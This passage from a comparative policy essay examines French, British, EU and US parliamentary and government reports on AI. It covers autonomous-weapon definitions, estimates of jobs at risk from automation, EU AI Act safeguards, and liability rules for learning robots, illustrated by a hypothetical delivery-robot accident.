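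The Lords committee found that Britain's position on autonomous weapons depended partly on the Ministry of Defence's definition, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that. Most other governments applied the word to weapons that could select and attack targets without a human, a much lower threshold. Britain could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons while building some that its allies would call autonomous. The committee asked for a definition closer to international usage within eight months. The government replied in June 2018 that the ministry had no plans to change its definition. When another Lords committee asked for a workable definition in 2023, the government declined to adopt one.

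A 2012 Pentagon directive already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The White House policy report of October 2016 called for a single government-wide policy.

The Delvaux resolution covers civil robots, but its model licence for users forbids turning any robot into a weapon. The European Parliament also wanted export controls on goods with military uses to apply to robotics. In September 2018 it called for negotiations on a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

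### Jobs

Estimates of the share of American jobs at risk ranged from 9% to 47%, mainly because researchers counted different things. According to the Executive Office of the President, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford reached the 47% figure by asking AI experts which occupations technology could plausibly replace within a decade or two. This method treats each occupation as a unit, so if bookkeeping looks automatable, every bookkeeper's job is counted as at risk.

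In a study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks within each job. People with the same job title may do different tasks, and most jobs include some that a machine cannot do. The three researchers estimated that machines could take over almost all the work in 9% of jobs.

A self-driving bus could do most of an intercity driver's work, but somebody would still have to look after the children on a school bus. The White House economists therefore judged that automation threatened 60–100% of driving jobs on city and intercity buses but only 30–40% on school and similar buses. Across all driving occupations, they estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million jobs.

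These figures describe what technology could do rather than what employers will do, and they leave out new jobs, so none of them is a forecast of unemployment. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Frey and Osborne's British figure of 35% did not account for political resistance, practical difficulties and the relative cost of human labour. For comparison, shrinking and closing American businesses already eliminated about 6% of jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

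Under both methods, poorly paid and less educated workers were most at risk. On the Oxford figures, 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. This finding looks weaker now that AI can write software and draft legal documents. Osborne had warned the Commons committee that algorithms were starting to do the work of junior lawyers and accountants.

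All the reports recommended training, but only the Executive Office of the President costed it. It suggested raising annual federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy. At $6,000 a person, this would retrain 2.5 million more people a year, compared with about 175,000 trained by the largest federal programme. The Office also recognised that training might not be enough, because American workers who lost their jobs still earned at least 10% less a decade later. It therefore proposed 26 weeks of unemployment benefit in every state, up to 52 more weeks where unemployment was high or rising fast, and wage insurance that would replace up to half of the lost pay when someone took a worse-paid job.

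French proposal 5 is narrower. De Ganay and Gillot wanted employers to send staff on courses during working hours, for example every five years, and suggested using the personal accounts in which French workers build up training rights. They expected new jobs in designing, training and checking AI systems. The mechanism is clear enough, but the proposal includes no budget and no help for people who retrain and still earn less.

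The Commons committee took no position on how many jobs were at risk. It demanded that the government publish its Digital Strategy, which had been due in January 2016 and appeared in March 2017. The Lords committee supported a planned national retraining scheme and wanted industry to match the public funding. The European Parliament asked the Commission to track which fields were gaining and losing jobs, and to study whether national social security systems would remain viable.

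### Safeguards that became law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains binding versions of several of these safeguards. Most apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in products such as lifts. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

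| Safeguard | Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Article 14: human overseers can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Logs | Article 12: high-risk systems record events automatically | Same dates |
| Transparency | Article 13: users of high-risk systems can interpret the output | Same dates |
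| Bias | Article 10: developers examine their data for possible bias and try to correct it | Same dates |
| Knowing a machine from a human | Article 50: people learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which addresses de Ganay and Gillot's warning that an abrupt stop could be dangerous. The similarity does not prove that their report influenced the Act, since the Commission held long consultations of its own before proposing it in April 2021, and emergency stops, logs and bans on discrimination were all familiar before 2016. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

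The disclosure rule in the European Union's AI Act is close to what the French rapporteurs wanted, though it exempts obvious cases and some police systems that detect crime. People in the EU who talk to a chatbot can already expect to be told that it is an AI system. The Act's guarantee of human oversight will not cover job applicants rejected by a recruitment system until December 2027.

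## Regulation, legal responsibility and the role of the state

OPECST voted on the de Ganay–Gillot report in March 2017, seven years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Of the bodies compared, only the European Parliament wanted a new law soon. The others thought legislators knew too little about AI to write good general rules. The disagreement was smaller than it looks, because "regulation" could mean limits on research, safety checks on products, or rules about who compensates an injured person.

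### Whether to legislate

In Proposal 1 of the French report, de Ganay and Gillot warned against heavy legal limits on AI research. They argued that strict rules would make AI products more expensive to develop and sell, and that precautionary limits on research would be unscientific and waste France's strengths in the field. They accepted that the law would have to adapt to new risks, but wanted any constraints on research to be European or international.

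This reasoning is stronger against limits on research than against rules for products. A laboratory can escape a French research rule by moving to London or Montreal, but a company that wants European customers must follow European product rules wherever it is based. The rapporteurs seem to have noticed the difference. In a footnote some 60 pages before proposal 1, they suggest that autonomous AI systems might one day have to go through a period of tests and observation and then be authorised before mass sale, as medicines are. This idea is not among the 15 proposals, although few others in any of these reports would constrain companies more.

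The AI Act also separates research from sale by exempting most research and development done before a system reaches the market. The weakness of this approach is that a very capable system could be dangerous even while its developer uses it only for in-house research.

The Obama administration planned to rely on existing regulators. According to a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), an academic comparison of the American, British and European reports, most people who answered the White House's request for information thought broad regulation of AI research or practice "inadvisable at this time". They considered the goals and structure of existing rules sufficient but thought the rules needed adapting. De Ganay and Gillot presented this as the White House's own view.

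The American model was the Department of Transportation, which was building up its own expertise, creating safe places for experiments and planning to allow more uses as evidence of safety accumulated. This approach suits self-driving cars, which already have a regulator, much better than general-purpose chatbots, because no single agency is responsible for everything a chatbot can do.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it too soon for sector-wide rules but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical and legal issues to begin at once. Among its witnesses, the trade body techUK warned that over-regulation could stall innovation, whereas Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported that researchers and companies were asking for a legal framework. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, told the committee that people trust airlines partly because the industry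 is highly regulated. If he was right, good rules could have helped reduce the public's reluctance to accept AI, which worried the French rapporteurs.

The European Parliament asked for a directive because it feared that member states would write conflicting rules and that European companies would have to follow standards set outside the Union. It also wanted a robot that had passed its tests in one member state not to have to repeat them in another. MEPs accepted the precautionary principle as a guide for testing robots in public and bringing them to market. But they too worried about stifling innovation, and proposed to regulate step by step, starting with liability for damage.

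In 2018 the Lords still saw no need for a general law. As the law firm Cooley (2018) explained to manufacturers, the committee thought that the regulators of each sector were best placed to judge what their sector needed. To give them a common basis, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed five principles:

- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
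- It should not weaken people's data rights or privacy.
- Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

Almost any government could accept the first principle, but the fifth is hard to reconcile with weapons that choose their own targets. The committee wanted the five principles to form the basis of a voluntary code that Parliament could later turn into law if necessary.

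The Lords' plan was a sensible response to a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to control once the harm is obvious. Waiting has drawbacks too. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Commons committee that judge-made law develops only after something has gone wrong, which can be expensive and stressful for the people affected.

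The British government did not turn the five principles into a general code. Its white paper of March 2023 set out a new list of five for existing regulators to apply, and only fairness and transparency clearly carried over from the earlier list. Britain still has no general AI law. According to Westminster Brief, members of the Lords were again discussing a cross-sector bill in June 2026.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

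Suppose a supermarket delivers groceries with a small wheeled robot. One company built the body and another wrote the software, which keeps learning from every trip. After some months, the robot has learned to save time by cutting a corner. While taking this shortcut, which nobody programmed, it knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the pedestrian could sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but would have to prove the injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two. MEPs thought this inadequate for robots that learn, because they can behave unpredictably even when every part works as intended.

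De Ganay and Gillot found four sets of liability rules in French law that might apply to robots: those for defective products, for animals, for people in someone's charge (such as children in their parents' care) and for things. French law treats a robot as a thing, so its "guardian", the person who uses, directs and controls it, must pay for the damage it causes. A supermarket that operates a robot certainly uses it, but the lawyers Arnaud Touati and Gary Cohen doubted that someone who can only switch an autonomous system on or off directs or controls it.

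The French report also describes a 2013 judgment in which France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that Google was not responsible for its automatic search suggestions because it had not intended them. The case concerned insults, where intention matters, so the ruling may not apply to a physical injury such as a broken wrist. The case still shows how a company can use automation as a defence.

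The European Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two bases for liability. Under **strict liability**, the pedestrian would only have to show that the robot's harmful behaviour caused the injury. This is simple for the victim, but someone must still decide which company is liable. MEPs suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. They also warned against confusing what a trainer taught the robot with what it learned by itself, as it learned the shortcut in this example.

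The alternative was a risk management approach, which places liability on whoever could have reduced the danger. The supermarket could have kept the robot off busy pavements, and the software company could have corrected every robot with one update. This approach encourages prevention, but the pedestrian might wait years while the two companies argued over which should have acted.

**Compulsory insurance** would shorten the wait. The robot's producer or owner would have to insure it, as car owners do, and a fund would pay if there was no cover. MEPs also suggested that companies might receive limited liability in return for paying into a fund. This should not affect the pedestrian's claim for the wrist, because MEPs did not want victims to get less for an injury just because a machine had caused it. They made an exception for damage to property, so the pedestrian might not recover the full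 price of a smashed laptop. One of the other rules would still be needed to settle which company's insurer ultimately pays.

The most controversial option was **electronic personality**, under which the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. An injured pedestrian, for example, would claim against the robot itself. Because a robot has no money of its own, compensation would have to come from a fund or insurance policy that people had paid for. The main difference from compulsory insurance would be that those people could escape any further claim.

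De Ganay and Gillot called legal personality for robots either baseless or wholly premature. They asked whether the person would be the whole robot or only its AI, which might move from one body to another. Their more serious objection was that manufacturers would stop feeling responsible. A software company whose robots paid for their own accidents would have less reason to correct the faults that caused them. De Ganay and Gillot preferred to explore a chain of responsibility, in which the maker of the body, the designer of the AI, the owner and the user could each bear a share, possibly with compulsory insurance. Except on legal personality, their position was close to what MEPs wanted.

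In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. They thought MEPs had overestimated what robots could do and were wrong to suppose that nobody could prove liability. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, and a company can act as a legal person only because people direct it.

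Delvaux, who had compared the proposed status with that of companies, replied that it might not be the right answer, but that existing law was inadequate for self-learning machines and the Commission should consider every option. This is a fair defence of the resolution, which asked only for a study and stated that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human. But the comparison with companies also supports the critics' case, because limited liability lets a company's owners risk only the money they invested.

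### What became of the liability proposals

The European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personality in October 2020, when MEPs resolved that AI systems did not need it. They proposed instead that operators of high-risk systems should be strictly liable and carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. Under this proposal, the supermarket would have had to pay if the delivery robot had counted as high-risk.

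The Commission's own proposal, the AI liability directive of 2022, was weaker. The pedestrian would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and sometimes presumed that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* points out that the AI Act does not fill the gap, since it does not cover compensation between private parties.

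Product law changed more. In October 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and allows courts to presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A pedestrian hit by a robot first sold in 2027 could therefore sue the maker of the robot or of its software without proving carelessness. A claim against the supermarket would still depend on national law.

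Britain chose to handle liability for self-driving cars through insurance. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described a government proposal to extend compulsory motor insurance to accidents that happen while the car is driving itself. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The act probably does not cover robots that travel on the pavement.

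The Lords committee found it unclear whether existing law was adequate for AI in general, and asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the question as soon as possible. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, another Lords committee made a similar request about large language models in 2024. New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018) also pointed out that getting answers from designers in another country is difficult in practice, which could make a case slow and expensive.

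In July 2025 the Law Commission (2025) still described liability for AI as a possible future project. It also discussed legal personality for AI as a radical option, even though the idea had been rejected in Brussels. The Law Commission has since begun a review of product liability.

In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement of the current law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that AI has no legal personality, and that liability without fault typically arises only when AI is part of a physical product. The pedestrian hit by the robot could use that rule, but a patient badly advised by a medical chatbot probably could not. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce expects judges to adapt existing law case by case. This approach leaves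 the Law Society's 2016 objection unanswered.

### Public bodies

The French, British and European reports all wanted public bodies to keep watch on AI, but gave them different tasks:

| Proposal | Main tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| French national ethics institute | Lead public debate, study side effects, coordinate research on explaining algorithms | A pilot committee on digital ethics started in 2019 and a permanent one followed in 2024 |
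| Commons standing commission on AI | Set out principles and advise on regulation, including any limits on AI's progress | It never came into being; the government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 |
| European agency for robotics and AI | Advise public authorities, monitor uses, recommend rules, possibly run a register of robots | No agency; the European AI Office opened within the Commission in 2024 |
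| Lords: rely on existing and planned bodies | Define the roles of the new Centre, the Office for AI and the AI Council | The AI Council closed in 2023, and the other two lost their separate identities in 2024 |

None of the proposed new bodies could have fined a company or stopped a product. The European agency came closest to a regulator, with its own budget and regulators on its staff. The French institute would have been one of the weakest, and de Ganay and Gillot suggested that private companies help pay for it, despite their doubts about corporate ethics initiatives. But they wanted social scientists, associations and campaign groups to take part, so that AI researchers would not be judging their own work.

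The Lords were content with the organisations that ministers had already announced, and Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* notes that they saw no need for an AI regulator. This avoided duplication but left AI policy dependent on small bodies that ministers could easily merge or close. More recent institutions have a more technical role. The British AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the most capable models, and France set up a similar institute for evaluation and security in 2025.

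### Public research and European champions

Proposal 6 of the French report was to restore the place of basic and public research. De Ganay and Gillot wanted projects to run for longer than the usual three to five years and to bring together specialities such as vision, learning and robotics. They also wanted the state to help create large labelled datasets, for example of French text or anonymised health records. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told them that fewer than 8% of applications to European calls for projects succeeded, and sometimes only 2%, and that these low rates made research expensive and conventional.

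The rapporteurs gave no cost estimate of their own but quoted Bertrand Braunschweig, the director of an Inria research centre near Paris, who thought France needed about €100 million a year for ten years from public and private sources. In March 2018, President Macron promised much more, €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. The White House had also made basic research a priority, because it thought companies were unlikely to pay for long-term work.

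Proposal 7 called for European champions, large companies that could compete with the American and Chinese ones. The rapporteurs wanted to follow the example of the aircraft maker Airbus and avoid a repeat of Quaero, a publicly funded search technology project that ended in 2013 with Google still dominant. They recognised that the EU might have to relax its merger rules to allow such champions. They also considered protective measures because foreign companies were "plundering" French laboratories of their researchers.

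In 2017 Airbus looked like a poor comparison, since a small team could still build a leading AI system. The comparison looks better now that training the largest models, like designing an airliner, costs a great deal. But a champion may also resist regulation. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 by three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The Lords had worried more about concentration, and warned against letting a few technology giants monopolise AI.

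### A common criticism

Cath and colleagues thought the American, British and European reports dealt well with many separate issues but lacked a long-term vision of a "good AI society". They thought the White House relied too much on industry to regulate itself. They praised the Commons' proposed commission and preferred the European Parliament's firmer approach to the "light touch" of the other two. They also saw a risk in all three reports that governments would use ethics training and education to pass their own responsibilities to companies and citizens. As a remedy, they proposed creating an independent international council and making human dignity the guiding principle.

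Some of Cath and colleagues' conclusions need qualification. They worked from the May 2016 draft of the European text, which they criticised for not making transparency a guiding principle. The resolution that MEPs adopted has a paragraph on that principle. All five authors also had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, where the Commons committee wanted to base its commission. Human dignity, which they admit some critics consider an empty concept, is too general a principle for deciding whether the supermarket or the software company should pay for the broken wrist.

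The journal accepted their article on 19 March 2017, five days after OPECST's vote, so it does not cover the French report. The criticism about passing on responsibility applies at least as well to that report, because de Ganay and Gillot wanted ethics courses for specialists and company money for several of their projects. Their emphasis on public research partly answers this criticism. As for the missing vision, they spoke of humanist values and AI "à la française" but did not describe the society they hoped for. They came closest in proposal 14, which calls for a debate to redefine a "shared" project for society, a wish the report attributes to de Ganay alone.
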